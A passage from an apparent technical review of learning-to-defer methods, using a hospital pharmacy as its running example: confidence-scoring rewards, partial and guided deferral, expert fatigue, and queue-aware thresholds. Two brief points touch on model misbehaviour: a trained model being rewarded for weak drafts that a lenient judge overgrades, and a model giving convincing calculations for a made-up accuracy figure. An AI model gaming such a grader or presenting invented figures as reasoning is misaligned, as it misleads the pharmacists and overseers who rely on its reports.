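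The same formula works for free-form answers if the grade replaces Y. The average reward is then highest when the model states the average grade of such drafts, which is the number the deferral rule needs. None of the work described here has tested this on long answers.

Other researchers arrived at similar rewards while trying to make models less overconfident. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) compares a proper scoring rule for the stated confidence with the usual reward for correctness alone. *Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident mistakes especially heavily. Training requires only a record of whether each answer was right, so nobody has to specify what the model's confidence should have been. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies this reward to a system that makes diagnoses.

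If the pharmacy already has graded drafts, it may not need reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) argues that when the right label is known, training directly on the scoring rule leads to the same result with less random variation. Reinforcement learning is necessary when only the outcome of the action taken is available. For example, deferring a question reveals how well the pharmacist answered it, but not how well the model would have.

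Like the other signals, stated confidence describes only the model. The pharmacy still needs a prediction of the pharmacist's grade and something outside the model to compare that prediction with the model's confidence.

### Choosing between a trained model and a separate router

The pharmacy's access to the model may decide which method it uses. Prompting works with any model, and a router needs only the signals that the provider releases. HILA and the reward-based methods change the model's weights, so they require an open model or a provider that offers the right kind of training. When a better model comes out, the pharmacy has to get new calibration data for a router or repeat the training on the new model.

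Training also takes far more data than fitting a confidence curve. HILA used about 8,000 groups of compared actions and 2,000 expert solutions, while Fanconi and van der Schaar fitted their curve to 100 answers. Every group in HILA includes the result of deferring, so the expert has to answer even the questions the model handles well. That is cheap when the expert is GPT-4o-mini but very expensive when it is a pharmacist. Reinforcement learning also produces new answers throughout training, far too many for people to grade. A judge model would have to grade them, and if it overgrades weak drafts, training will reward the model for writing more of them.

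HILA is harder to adapt to a new pharmacist than a router is. Its model learned when to defer by training on one expert's successes and failures, and this knowledge is spread through its weights. If the hospital hires a transplant specialist, the model won't defer more transplant questions until it has trained on her answers. A router that predicts the model's and the expert's grades separately needs only a new prediction of her grade.

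The router is also easier to audit. If a doctor complains about a harmful answer, the pharmacy can look up the predicted grades, the deferral cost and the threshold, and see which was wrong. If the model itself decided when to defer, the pharmacy would have to infer the threshold from hundreds of test cases, as DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju did. A written explanation from the model is not a substitute, because Qwen's calculations looked just as convincing when the accuracy figure was made up.

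The best reason to train the model is that its answers can improve. In HILA, learning from the expert's solutions helped more than learning when to ask. A pharmacy with an open model could fine-tune it on good past replies, whatever method the pharmacy uses to decide when to defer. It could also train the model to state its confidence and pass that number to the router as another signal. The deferral cost then stays outside the model, so the pharmacy can raise it when two pharmacists are ill and lower it when they return.

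## Choosing what to pass to the expert

So far, deferring has meant giving the pharmacist a whole question. If only part of the model's draft is in doubt, the system can ask her about only that part. It can also choose whether to show her the draft.

### One doubtful dose

Suppose the model writes a 300-word reply to the statin question. The reply advises against all statins, recommends evolocumab, offers bempedoic acid as an alternative with a dose, and ends with advice on monitoring. The model has written ten drafts, and they agree on everything except the dose of bempedoic acid. The pharmacy has several options:

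| What the system does | What the pharmacist does | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Defers the whole question | Writes the full reply | She repeats work that the model did well |
| Defers everything from the dose onwards | Finishes the draft | She has to build on a beginning she might have written differently |
| Defers only the dose | Supplies one figure | Nobody checks the rest |
| Asks the ward for a missing fact first | Nothing, if the fact settles the dose | The doctor waits, and the fact may not help |

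The expert needs to see the beginning of the draft to finish it. If she instead writes the full reply or supplies only the dose, the system can show her the draft or withhold it.

Suppose the draft earns a grade of 0.90 if its dose is right and 0.20 if it is wrong, and the dose has a 70% chance of being right. The draft's expected grade is 0.69. As before, the pharmacist's own replies average 0.85 and deferring carries a penalty of 0.10, so deferring scores 0.75 on average. A router that can only send the draft or defer will therefore give her the whole question. If it can ask her for the dose alone, and she gets it right 95% of the time, the draft's expected grade rises to 0.865. Subtracting 0.02 for her time leaves 0.845.

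This assumes that the rest of the draft is right. A 14% chance of another serious error, one that would reduce the reply's value to 0.20 whatever the dose, would eliminate the advantage over deferring the whole question. Agreement among the drafts can't rule out such an error, since the model may repeat it every time.

### Handing over part of the text

Rayan and Tewari developed two routers for partial deferral. The token-level router makes a decision before every token. It reads the question and the text so far, which may mix the model's tokens with the expert's, and computes a score r. If r is at least 0, the expert supplies the next token. The training loss for each token is

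ℓ · log(1 + e^(−r)) + c · log(1 + e^r)

where ℓ is the model's loss on that token and c is the cost of getting it from the expert. This is the two-stage surrogate from earlier, applied to one token at a time, so the router learns to defer when the expected ℓ is higher than the expected c. Early corrections can be especially valuable. If the model is about to write that a low dose is safe, one different word may change everything that follows.

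The one-time router picks a single point at which the expert takes over and finishes the text. Its options include the very beginning, which defers everything, and the very end, which defers nothing. During training, the expert completes each text from every possible point, and a program scores the results. The cost of a point is the loss of the combined text plus a fee for each token the expert writes. The router then minimises

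Σ (c_max − c_j) · (−log p_j)

where c_j is the cost of point j, c_max is the highest of these costs and p_j is the router's probability for point j. Suppose deferring everything costs 0.35, deferring from the dose onwards costs 0.20 and deferring nothing costs 0.40. The weights are 0.05, 0.20 and 0, so the router should learn probabilities of 20%, 80% and 0%.

Rayan and Tewari tested both routers on one-sentence news summaries of up to 20 tokens. The expert was a language model, t5-base, and a smaller version of it, t5-small, wrote the drafts. They plotted the loss in quality against the number of tokens deferred and measured the area under the curve. The table shows how much each method reduced this area compared with deferring at random:

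| What the router defers | How it decides | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Whole summaries | Best of seven methods | 0.35% |
| Everything after one point | Trained router | 2.35% |
| Single tokens | Threshold on the token's probability | 5.48% |
| Single tokens | Trained router | 7.63% |
| Any number of tokens | Perfect router | 15.48% |

A simple threshold on single tokens did much better than any method that deferred whole summaries, so most of the gain came from deferring smaller pieces rather than from training. The benefit of the one-time router is uncertain. The paper reports the spread of its result over five runs of 100 summaries as 4.03 percentage points in one table and 0.80 in another. The router did best with 4 points to choose from, and its advantage fell by about half with 21. A pharmacy might therefore only need to let the router choose among paragraph breaks.

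Token-level deferral doesn't suit a person. To supply one word mid-sentence, a pharmacist must read the question and the text so far, then look up the drug interaction. That takes almost as long as writing the whole paragraph. A fee for each token is reasonable when deferring to a language model, but it badly underestimates how much of the pharmacist's time an interruption takes.

The pharmacist is more like the expert in Rayan and Tewari's other experiment, a program that finds short routes through 50 cities. Choosing a single city takes the program about as much work as completing the route, so they tested only the one-time router. It reduced the area by 11.52%, compared with 6.23% for the best whole-route method. Training even this router would require a lot of work from a pharmacist. Each of the 2,400 training examples has 4 options, one of which is not to defer, so the expert has to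 write 3 endings per example, or 7,200 in total.

Matching words against a reference is also a poor way to measure quality here. Rayan and Tewari scored summaries by the words they shared with a reference, and the token-level router counted a token as right if it appeared anywhere in the reference. A router trained this way on pharmacy replies could accept a dose that the reference gives for a different drug.

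To pass only the doubtful dose to the pharmacist, the pharmacy needs a router that selects one continuous passage, which Rayan and Tewari suggest for future work. Until one exists, a program could split the draft into separate claims, compute a signal for each and apply the ordinary deferral rule to it. Each claim would need its own predicted grade, and the pharmacy would have to count the time the pharmacist spends reading the surrounding text.

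### Asking for a missing fact first

Suppose the right dose depends on whether the patient is about to start dialysis, and the doctor didn't mention it. Asking the ward subtracts 0.03 from the value of the outcome. If the ward's answer settles the dose, the draft can be sent, which is worth 0.90. If it doesn't, the whole question goes to the pharmacist, which is worth 0.75. Asking first is then better than deferring to the pharmacist immediately if the ward's answer has more than a 20% chance of settling the dose.

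It is harder for a model to recognise when this is the case. In Yang and Wu's test on synthetic patients, whose records were often incomplete, a model that chose to ask then saw a list of unanswered questions and picked one. After receiving the answer from the patient's record, it had to make a diagnosis or defer. The three models' first choices show how different their policies were:

| First choice | Qwen 3.8 27B | Gemini 3.7 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
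|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnose | 18.5% | 65.0% | 53.5% |
| Ask | 65.0% | 33.5% | 21.0% |
| Defer | 16.5% | 1.5% | 25.5% |
| Ask, when the record was complete | 50% | 6% | 2% |

The last row counts requests that nobody could fulfil. The models had no indication that the record was complete, so these requests weren't necessarily mistakes, and on a real ward there is almost always more to ask about. But a pharmacy that used Qwen would need a rule for questions the ward can't answer, such as passing them to the pharmacist.

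Qwen made a diagnosis more often after a fact it had chosen than after a random one. This difference, measured on 105 cases, is inconclusive because it fell just inside the usual limit for significance on one statistical test and just outside on another. Choosing the fact led to 6 more right diagnoses and 5 more wrong ones. The two facts were different in 81 cases. The chosen fact led to a better outcome in 16 of these, the random fact did in another 16, and the remaining 49 were ties.

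The published counts also imply that 25 of Qwen's 30 wrong diagnoses came after it had asked for a fact. It was right in 32 of the 37 cases it diagnosed immediately, but in only 46 of the 71 it diagnosed after asking. The second group was probably harder, so asking didn't necessarily cause the mistakes. Still, an answer from the ward isn't a good enough reason to send the draft. The system should compute its signals again with the new fact and defer if the predicted grade is still too low.

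### Asking while writing

Yang and Wu's models picked a diagnosis from a list. In *Closing Ambient Clinical Documentation Gaps with Automated Provider Queries*, Cohen, Shah and colleagues (2026) tested a system that asks clinicians questions to update written notes. The system drafts a note from the transcript of a doctor's visit, asks the clinician a question of up to 20 words, and updates the note using an answer of up to 5 words. It can ask up to five questions and can stop earlier.

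A language model first classified the facts missing from drafts for 3,000 real visits. A clinician could have supplied about 47% of these facts in a few words, such as an examination finding that nobody said aloud. Another 33% were in the patient's record and 15% were in the transcript, so asking a person is the wrong way to recover them. A pharmacy system should likewise look for a filtration rate in the patient's record, if it has access, before it interrupts the ward staff.

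On the real visits, asking up to five questions increased the share of the reference note's facts that appeared in the draft from 46.9% to 48.8%. The share rose more, from 67.7% to 74.0%, on simulated visits in which the researchers had removed information by replacing some facts with phrases such as "same as last time". A related task was to list the tests and treatments that the doctor had ordered. On this task, asking questions lowered the score slightly, from 70.5 to 69.1, when the transcript was intact.

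The system asked 21,309 questions about real visits, for notes and billing codes, and 9% of them made the result worse. In 39% of these cases, the answer was already clear from the draft or transcript. In 40%, the answer added nothing new, but the system rewrote the text anyway. Simple questions, such as yes-or-no questions and requests for one fact, produced nearly all of the improvement in the notes, so the system could have skipped the harder ones.

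Cohen and colleagues describe their figures as a ceiling because the clinician was simulated and had access to the original transcript and the reference note. Claude Opus 4.6 simulated the clinician, wrote the drafts and questions, and scored the results, so its scores may be biased towards its own work. The score for notes measures only whether the right facts are present, so a false statement added during a rewrite wouldn't lower it. After the ward or the pharmacist supplies one fact, the safest update is to change only the passage that depends on it.

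### Combining the expert's knowledge with the model's

In ordinary deferral, either the model or the expert answers, and the other's knowledge goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with four equally likely labels, each corresponding to a different combination of two yes-or-no facts. The model knows one fact and the expert knows the other. Each can rule out two labels but must guess between the other two, so each is right half the time. Deferral can't raise the accuracy above 50%, because whichever one answers still knows only one fact. A model given the expert's fact as well as its own is always right.

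Their alternative, Learning to Ask, trains two models and a router. The standard model sees only the input. The enriched model also sees what the expert contributes, which could be a prediction, a degree of uncertainty or a written report. The router calls on the expert when

expected loss of the standard model − expected loss of the enriched model > τ

where τ is set so that the expert handles no more than an agreed share of cases. The right comparison is therefore how much the expert's input improves the model's answer, and not how well the expert would do alone. A pharmacist who knows only that the patient is about to start dialysis can still be worth asking.

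The researchers tested this on about 4,400 chest X-rays, where the task was to decide whether each was healthy. At least three physicians had examined every image for four conditions, and a program simulated the expert from their votes. When the expert gave only a verdict of healthy or unhealthy, Learning to Ask did no better than ordinary deferral. When the expert gave the share of physicians who had reported each condition, accuracy improved by up to about 5%, in tests where the expert handled 90% of the images. The system was more accurate than either the expert or the model alone only when the expert handled at least 95% of the images.

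That would save an expert very little work. The comparison also favours the richer input, because the shares combine the opinions of several physicians while the simulated verdict represents only one. Still, the results suggest that a pharmacy should ask for more than a yes or no. An answer like "Halve the dose, because his kidney function is still falling" gives the model information it can use elsewhere in the reply, such as in the advice on monitoring.

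Learning to Ask covers only tasks where the output is a label, so it doesn't test whether a language model would use such a comment correctly. The model could insert the new dose but leave in a sentence that contradicts it. If the model writes the final version, the pharmacy needs to grade that version and treat the pharmacist's comment as an input to the model.

### Giving the expert the model's prediction

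*Trustworthy and Practical AI for Healthcare* (Strong, Men and Noble, 2025) proposes guided deferral, in which the expert receives the model's prediction and reasons with each deferred case. The model reads reports on MRI scans of the lower spine and predicts whether three kinds of narrowing are present at each of six levels. For each prediction, it writes the best reason for, the best reason against, a conclusion and a probability. In one example, the report describes a narrowed opening that compresses a nerve but does not name the disorder. The model's output includes both facts and gives a probability of 60%.

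The researchers ran a pilot study with 20 people who had biomedical backgrounds but didn't specialise in spinal disorders. They chose the 30 least certain of 540 test predictions. For each case, participants first read the report and answered. If their answer matched the model's, they moved on to the next case. Otherwise, they saw the guidance and could keep or change their answer.

Every participant became more accurate with guidance, and on average they did better than the model alone. Whether they changed their answers depended on whether the model was right, so they weren't simply giving in to it. The improvement might be smaller with specialists.

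The pilot again used a classification task, and its yes-or-no format makes guidance easier to use because whenever a participant disagreed with the model, one of them had to be right. With free-form answers, both can be wrong, as when a pharmacist and a model recommend two different incorrect doses. The pilot also didn't show guidance to participants who made the same mistake as the model, so the guidance couldn't help them in those cases.

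The guidance included the model's stated probability, which was less reliable than the probability the router used to decide whether to defer. The router's probability came from a probe that read the model's activations. On a measure of calibration error adjusted for the rarity of positive findings, where 0 is perfect, the stated probability scored 0.23 and the probe scored 0.08. A pharmacy that shows its pharmacists a probability should show the better-calibrated one.

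### Sending the draft or withholding it

A draft can save the pharmacist time and remind her of something she would have left out. It can also anchor her, keeping her reply closer to the draft than if she had started from nothing. Strong and colleagues warn about anchoring, but their pilot doesn't measure it, because participants committed to an answer before seeing the model's. The earlier finding that graders drift towards a grade they have already seen is a reason for concern. None of the studies described here measures how a draft changes an expert's written reply or how much time it saves.

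A pharmacy can at least work out how much anchoring it could tolerate. Suppose sending the pharmacist a draft halves the deferral cost from 0.10 to 0.05. Half of the deferred drafts contain a serious error, and if she leaves it in, her reply is worth 0.20 instead of 0.85. If she overlooks 10% of these errors, the average loss is 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.65 ≈ 0.03 per question. This is less than the 0.05 saved, so sending the draft is worthwhile. If she overlooks 20%, the loss is about 0.07, which exceeds the saving. The break-even rate is about 15%.

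The case for withholding the draft from the pharmacist gets stronger as the router improves. A good router defers mainly bad drafts, so she sees errors more often than she would in a random sample, and less of each draft is worth keeping. Partial deferral is different because the router treats most of the text as reliable and flags only the rest. The draft is then useful, but she may not read the unflagged parts critically.

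What to pass along may also depend on which expert receives the question. A draft might help a junior pharmacist but only slow down a senior physician. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats the choice of expert and information as a single decision. It scores each combination by its expected error plus penalties for using the expert and sending the information. The best policy finds the lowest-scoring option for each expert, which may be to send nothing extra, and then picks the expert with the lowest score.

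Training the two choices with separate scores and multiplying their losses can send a question to the wrong expert. Suppose the physician costs 0.10 without the draft and 0.90 with it, while the junior pharmacist costs 0.20 either way. The question should go to the physician without the draft. With one common loss, however, the router compares 2√(0.10 × 0.90) = 0.60 with 2√(0.20 × 0.20) = 0.40 and picks the junior pharmacist. The 0.90 counts against the physician even though the draft should not be passed. Montreuil and colleagues avoid this by estimating the error of each combination separately and adding the fees afterwards.

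They tested the method on fact-checking and fraud detection, with machine-learning models as the experts and search results or extra transaction data as the information. Its total cost was the lowest at every fee they tried, but by small margins, such as 0.576 against 0.584 for a standard method on fact-checking. Their training data included every expert's answer without the extra information. These answers are easy to collect from models, because a model's first answer to a question doesn't affect its second. A pharmacist who has already written a reply can't consider the same question afresh when she is then given a draft.

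The pharmacy would therefore have to compare different questions. It could send the draft with a randomly chosen half of deferred questions and withhold it from the rest, then record how long each reply takes and have blinded graders score the replies. Average grades alone could hide anchoring, since a draft might improve some replies and worsen others. The graders should also check how often an error in the draft appears in the pharmacist's reply, and how often the same error appears when she hasn't seen the draft.

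Until it has such results, the pharmacy can avoid most of the problem with the bempedoic acid dose by asking the pharmacist a narrow question. It can give her the patient's details and ask what dose, if any, is suitable, without showing her the model's figure. If her answer matches the draft, the reply can go out. If it doesn't, she should see the whole draft, because a wrong dose may be a sign that the model got something else about the patient wrong.

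## Allowing for experts who err, change and have limited time

Many of the experiments described so far assume that the expert is always right and answers at once. But a pharmacist can make mistakes, and may be too busy with other work to answer immediately. Zellinger and Thomson made both assumptions and leave modelling the abilities of real experts to future work.

Suppose the pharmacist's replies have an average grade of 0.85 overall, but only 0.60 on questions that are hard for the model. On one of these questions, the model's draft has an expected grade of 0.55, and deferring carries a penalty of 0.10. The router would calculate a gain of 0.35 from deferring if it treated her as perfect, and 0.20 if it used her overall average. Deferring is actually worth 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50, which is 0.05 less than using the draft. The earlier rule for a fallible expert would prevent this loss if the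 router had her expected grade for this kind of question.

An image test by Mozannar and Sontag shows how much the choice of cases affects the expert's accuracy. In one version, their simulated expert could recognise only 10 of 100 kinds of object. It was right on 47% of the images that their trained rule deferred, but on only 18% of those that a confidence-based baseline deferred. Yet the two systems' overall accuracy was almost the same, at 78.7% and 78.5%. Overall accuracy therefore may not show that the expert gets most of the deferred cases wrong.

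### Estimating skill from a few graded replies

The pharmacist's past grades can be averaged separately for each type of question, but the average for transplant questions is unreliable if she has answered only four. A common remedy is to pull it towards her overall average by adding a few imaginary answers graded at that level. With six extra answers at 0.85 and four real ones averaging 0.60, the estimate is (4 × 0.60 + 6 × 0.85) / 10 = 0.75. After 40 real answers with the same average, it falls to 0.63. For the draft worth 0.55, the router would defer at first and stop after enough real answers had been graded. The pharmacy can choose the number of extra answers by testing which value best predicts grades it has held back.

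*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) replaces fixed types with a learned comparison. One network takes a small set of an expert's past decisions, each with an image, the true label and the expert's label. A second network compares a new image with these examples and predicts whether the expert will label it correctly. For a pharmacy, the examples would be questions, replies and grades, and the output would be an expected grade. A pharmacy with three pharmacists has few records to train such a network on, so the adjusted average is a better starting point.

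### Choosing among several experts

With several experts, the router compares each one's expected grade minus the cost of asking. Small samples often produce ties, such as when two pharmacists have each had three of four replies on kidney dosing accepted. Bary and colleagues, whose method picks the expert who best distinguishes the labels still in question, suggest breaking ties by overall accuracy or by cost. Their method gives a score of zero to any expert with no relevant record. This is cautious, but a newly hired specialist might never receive the questions needed to build a record.

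One solution is to choose at random now and then, as *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) does for classification when experts come and go and their accuracy changes. The system usually takes the available option with the highest score, and otherwise picks any available option at random. Suppose it can send the draft, ask a junior pharmacist or ask a senior physician. If it picks at random 6% of the time, each option gets at least 2% of the questions. The system learns only how well the chosen option did. Under the paper's assumptions, the bound on the average extra loss halves each time the number of questions grows eightfold.

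A pharmacy would have to randomise only between experts, or defer extra questions, because it can't send a dangerous draft just to gather data. It would also have to collect feedback on the drafts it sends. Dang and colleagues assume feedback on every chosen action, but a pharmacy doesn't automatically find out whether a draft was good. The random sample of graded drafts recommended earlier would supply some of this feedback.

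A record can also become outdated when the questions change. Pearson, Alves and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Systems for Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that the system should then switch to another deferral policy. They tested two ways to do this on fraud detection and report better results than existing methods. After a new transplant unit opens, the pharmacy could switch to sending all transplant questions to a senior physician until it has enough grades to estimate who answers them best.

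### When an expert's accuracy changes during the day

*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) deals with faster changes in experts, such as fatigue. It cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, in which the share of healthy cases they correctly identified fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning.

Their router is a recurrent network, which carries information forward from one case to the next. For each case, it receives the input and whether the expert was right on the most recent deferred case, even if the system has answered other cases itself since then. During training, the network receives the expert's result on every case, so it also learns how the expert's accuracy usually changes over time. As a simpler alternative, the researchers trained a separate deferral rule for each position in the sequence.

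In the main test, the system labelled photographs in sequences of 50 and could defer to a simulated expert. The expert's accuracy followed that of one of three real annotators whose performance had drifted. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system:

| Router | Annotator 454 | Annotator 1004 | Annotator 54 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores time | 90.4% | 91.5% | 93.9% |
| Recurrent, without the expert's recent results | 93.3% | 93.6% | 94.8% |
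| Recurrent, with the expert's recent results | 93.7% | 93.7% | 94.8% |

Most of the improvement came from learning when each expert tends to do badly. The expert's recent results added at most 0.36 percentage points, but they helped more when the expert departed from the usual pattern. For annotator 454, they added 0.58 points during a sudden 15-point drop in accuracy.

The researchers also replayed 200 real answers from each annotator. The recurrent router beat the one that ignored time by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, although the last difference could be due to chance. These were the only human answers in the tests, and the annotators had given them before the system existed. In a test on chest X-rays, a program simulated an expert based on a study of tired radiologists, with the drift exaggerated to make the methods easier to compare. In a test on hate speech, the researchers made up the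 drift patterns. In both tests, the recurrent router did better than the one that ignored time.

For written replies, the router would need a grade for each reply instead of a right-or-wrong result, and the grade would have to arrive during the same shift. In the photograph test, giving the router results only every 10 cases reduced their benefit for annotator 454 from 0.36 to 0.15 points. A pharmacy that grades replies days later would gain little from recent results, but it could still give the router the hour and the number of questions the pharmacist has already answered. The pharmacy should compare her grades on similar questions, since lower grades in the afternoon might only mean that the questions are harder then.

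Mou and colleagues point out that if the system rarely defers to a tired expert, it can't detect when she recovers. They also warn that an employer could use these records to monitor individual workers, and recommend using them only for deferral decisions.

### Correcting the expert's answer

An expert who makes predictable mistakes may still be worth asking. Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues (2026), in *A Query Is Not a Commitment*, study this for numerical forecasts. Before paying for an expert's forecast m, the system chooses a correction function Δ. Its final forecast is

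m + Δ(m − h)

where h is the system's own forecast. The correction can therefore depend on how far the two disagree.

Suppose the system's own temperature forecasts have an average squared error of 3. The expert's forecasts are always 2 degrees too high, and random noise adds a squared error of 1, so their average squared error is 2² + 1 = 5. With a fee of 0.5 for asking, the total loss is 5.5 if the system uses the expert's forecast unchanged, so it shouldn't ask. If it subtracts 2 degrees from the forecast, the total loss falls to 1.5, so it should ask.

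The system has to learn how to correct an expert's answers while deciding whether to ask her. Its first corrections may be poor, which makes her seem less useful than she could be. If it then stops asking her, it can't improve the corrections. The algorithm therefore gives experts a bonus when it is uncertain how accurate their corrected answers could become.

Montreuil and colleagues tested this on one synthetic stream of data and on weather data from Melbourne, Jena and Delhi. The experts were simulated sensors or trained forecasting models, not humans. The total cost, including fees, was 2% to 7% lower than that of the best competing method. None of the competing methods corrected the answers. When the researchers gave two simpler routers the same correction method, one did equally well on three of the four streams. The improvement therefore seems to come mainly from the correction rather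 than from better decisions about whom to ask.

This method doesn't transfer directly to written advice, because a draft can't meaningfully be subtracted from a reply. The system also received the true outcome in every round, even when it hadn't consulted anyone, whereas a pharmacy may never learn the best answer. The nearest equivalent would be an edit that corrects for an expert's known habit, such as adding a monitoring schedule for a pharmacist who tends to leave it out. A program that made such edits without telling her could introduce mistakes under her name. It would be safer to remind her before she replies and let her approve the change.

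### A threshold that falls as the queue grows

Even a perfect expert can become a bottleneck. Saketos and colleagues developed an algorithm called KL-PBD for this case. It works as follows:

1. The language model writes 20 answers to a question, and the agreement among them determines the confidence level.
2. For each level, the program records how often the model was right on questions that experts have finished reviewing.
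3. It computes a cautious lower estimate of the model's accuracy at that level.
4. It calculates the cost of adding one more question to the current queue.
5. It defers if the expected cost of a wrong answer, based on the cautious estimate, is higher than the cost of deferring.

If w is the cost of a wrong answer and d(b) is the cost of deferring when b questions are already waiting, the rule is to defer when the accuracy estimate is below

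1 − d(b)/w.

This is the earlier rule for a perfect expert, with a deferral cost that depends on the queue. The cost includes the expert's time, the wait for this question and the added wait for questions that join behind it. The algorithm computes this cost by working backwards from the last question in the planned period.

In the main experiments, a wrong answer cost 1, an expert's review cost 0.25, and each waiting question cost 0.03 per round. One new question arrived in each round, and the experts had a 35% chance of finishing one. If no later questions join the queue, a new one waits (b + 1)/0.35 − 1 rounds on average, which gives these thresholds:

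| Questions already waiting | Cost of deferring | Defer if accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.31 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.39 | 61% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 44% |
| 5 | 0.73 | 27% |
| 7 | 0.91 | 9% |

Later arrivals can only lower these thresholds further. With these thresholds, a statin draft with a 65% chance of being right would go to the pharmacist if no questions were waiting, but straight to the ward if one was already waiting. In the experiments, the queue could hold eight questions, and when it was full the system sent every new answer without review, however doubtful.

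That would be unacceptable in a pharmacy. For non-urgent questions, an extra hour's wait should do much less harm than a wrong dose. The pharmacy should also set a minimum accuracy and send out no draft that falls below it. When the queue is full, it can tell the ward to expect a delay.

### Why the accuracy estimate must be cautious

KL-PBD gets feedback on the model's answer only when an expert reviews the question. Suppose the model is right 60% of the time at some confidence level, and the first answer an expert reviews at that level happens to be right. The observed accuracy is then 100%. A router that relies on this average will stop deferring at that level, so it won't get the reviews that would correct the estimate. An estimate that is too low corrects itself, because it leads to more deferrals and more reviews.

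KL-PBD therefore uses the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the record. If the model was right in a fraction ĥ of n reviewed cases, this is the smallest q for which

n · [ĥ log(ĥ/q) + (1 − ĥ) log((1 − ĥ)/(1 − q))] ≤ log T + log log T

where T is the total number of questions the system expects to handle. The expression in square brackets measures how far the observed accuracy is from q. With T = 100,000 and an observed accuracy of 90%, the cautious estimate is 34% after 20 reviews, 75% after 200 and 86% after 2,000. With a threshold of 69%, the system would still defer after 20 reviews but not after 200.

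Saketos and colleagues compared KL-PBD with a version that used plain averages. In one set of 100 runs, the plain version's extra loss from poor decisions ranged from 11 to 10,658, depending on chance results early in the run. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, runs that deferred less tended to have higher extra losses.

### What the queue experiments found

The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), NuminaMath (competition mathematics) and MedMCQA (multiple-choice medical exams). The answers were numbers, mathematical expressions or option letters, and the "expert" always supplied the reference answer. Saketos and colleagues measured regret, which is the extra cost compared with a policy that knows the model's true accuracy at every confidence level. A regret of 100 equals the cost of 100 wrong answers. These are the results for Qwen3-4B after 100,000 questions:

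| Method | GSM8K | NuminaMath | MedMCQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL-PBD | 100 | 424 | 100 |
| KL-PBD+, a less cautious version | 35 | 108 | 40 |
| Plain averages | 426 | 1,057 | 2,237 |
| Treats 80% agreement as 80% accuracy | 256 | 232 | 2,579 |
| KL-PBD+ without allowance for the queue | 71 | 4,985 | 5,248 |

Allowing for the queue made little difference on GSM8K, because the model was right about 95% of the time and rarely needed an expert, but it was essential on the other two datasets. On NuminaMath, KL-PBD's caution made it defer so often while it was learning that simply trusting the agreement score worked better.

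Low regret doesn't mean the answers were good. On MedMCQA, the model's accuracy was about the same at every level of agreement below 100%, and it was right only 79% of the time when all 20 answers agreed. KL-PBD learned this quickly, but its regret was measured against a policy that used the same poor signal.

Faster experts made the system much more accurate. In a simulation where the model alone was right 68% of the time, the system was right 77% of the time if the experts had a 20% chance of finishing a review in each round, and 99% of the time if they finished every review before the next question arrived. A pharmacy with a long queue may therefore gain more from another pharmacist than from a better router.

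If the expert can make mistakes, her reviews also become an unreliable measure of the model's accuracy. Suppose the model and the pharmacist are each right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and never the same. Her answer will match the model's only 81% of the time, so the model will seem less accurate than it is. If they share some mistakes, she will mark those wrong answers as right. An occasional second review by a senior physician would help measure both problems.

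With free text, the pharmacist or a judge model would also have to grade the drafts that the system withholds, because the pharmacist doesn't automatically grade them when she writes her own replies. KL-PBD's lower estimate also works for grades between 0 and 1, but a pharmacy may take years to receive 100,000 questions, so it should use far fewer than 21 confidence levels. The pharmacy should also measure how long different questions take, because Saketos and colleagues note that experts may take longer to review questions with low confidence.

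### How models share a task with a person

Most of these experiments use a separate router, but in *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026), language models themselves decide when to involve a human partner. A model and a person each controlled one figure in a small maze, and the team won when either figure reached the exit. On each turn, the model could move its own figure, ask the person to move in a suggested direction, or let the person choose. The model saw the whole maze, but the person saw only the area around their own figure. Four of the paper's authors played the human role, across 480 games in total.

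Three of the four models had solved at least 98% of similar mazes alone, while Command R had solved 22%. The table shows how often each model gave the first move to the person:

| Model | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

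The three stronger models usually involved the person when the person had an advantage. Command R involved the person more often, but without regard to who had the shorter route. A high deferral rate can therefore mean that a model can't do the task or judge well when to ask for help.

The study is limited evidence about human collaboration because it had only four models and four players, and the players were also the researchers. The person's advantage was also unusually easy to work out, because the model could count the steps on the map. It is harder to tell from a question about statins whether the pharmacist will do better. The models always suggested a direction when they gave the person the first move, so the study doesn't show how well people would have done without advice.

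### How hospital staff handle written questions

*Learnings from a Large-Scale Deployment of an LLM-Powered Expert-in-the-Loop Healthcare Chatbot* (2024) reports on 24 weeks of use in a hospital. Patients and their caregivers asked a chatbot questions, and hospital staff checked its answers. The staff reviewed answers rather than handling deferred questions, but the study still shows what happens when busy staff receive written questions.

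Verification took 160 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 135 minutes. After marking an answer wrong, experts corrected it in 1.6 minutes on average. Much of the delay was therefore probably time before anyone looked at the question. A pharmacy should measure that time as well as the time taken to write a reply when it sets the waiting cost.

Staff never verified 1.3% of medical questions and 25.1% of logistical ones. They had marked 12% of these answers as wrong but hadn't supplied a correction, despite reminders. Queue models such as the one behind KL-PBD assume that somebody eventually answers every deferred question. If the pharmacist's replies averaged 0.85, but a quarter of the pharmacy's deferred questions got no reply and scored 0, deferral would be worth about 0.75 × 0.85 − 0.10 = 0.54, slightly less than a draft worth 0.55. The pharmacy needs a second person who takes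 over unanswered questions after a fixed time.

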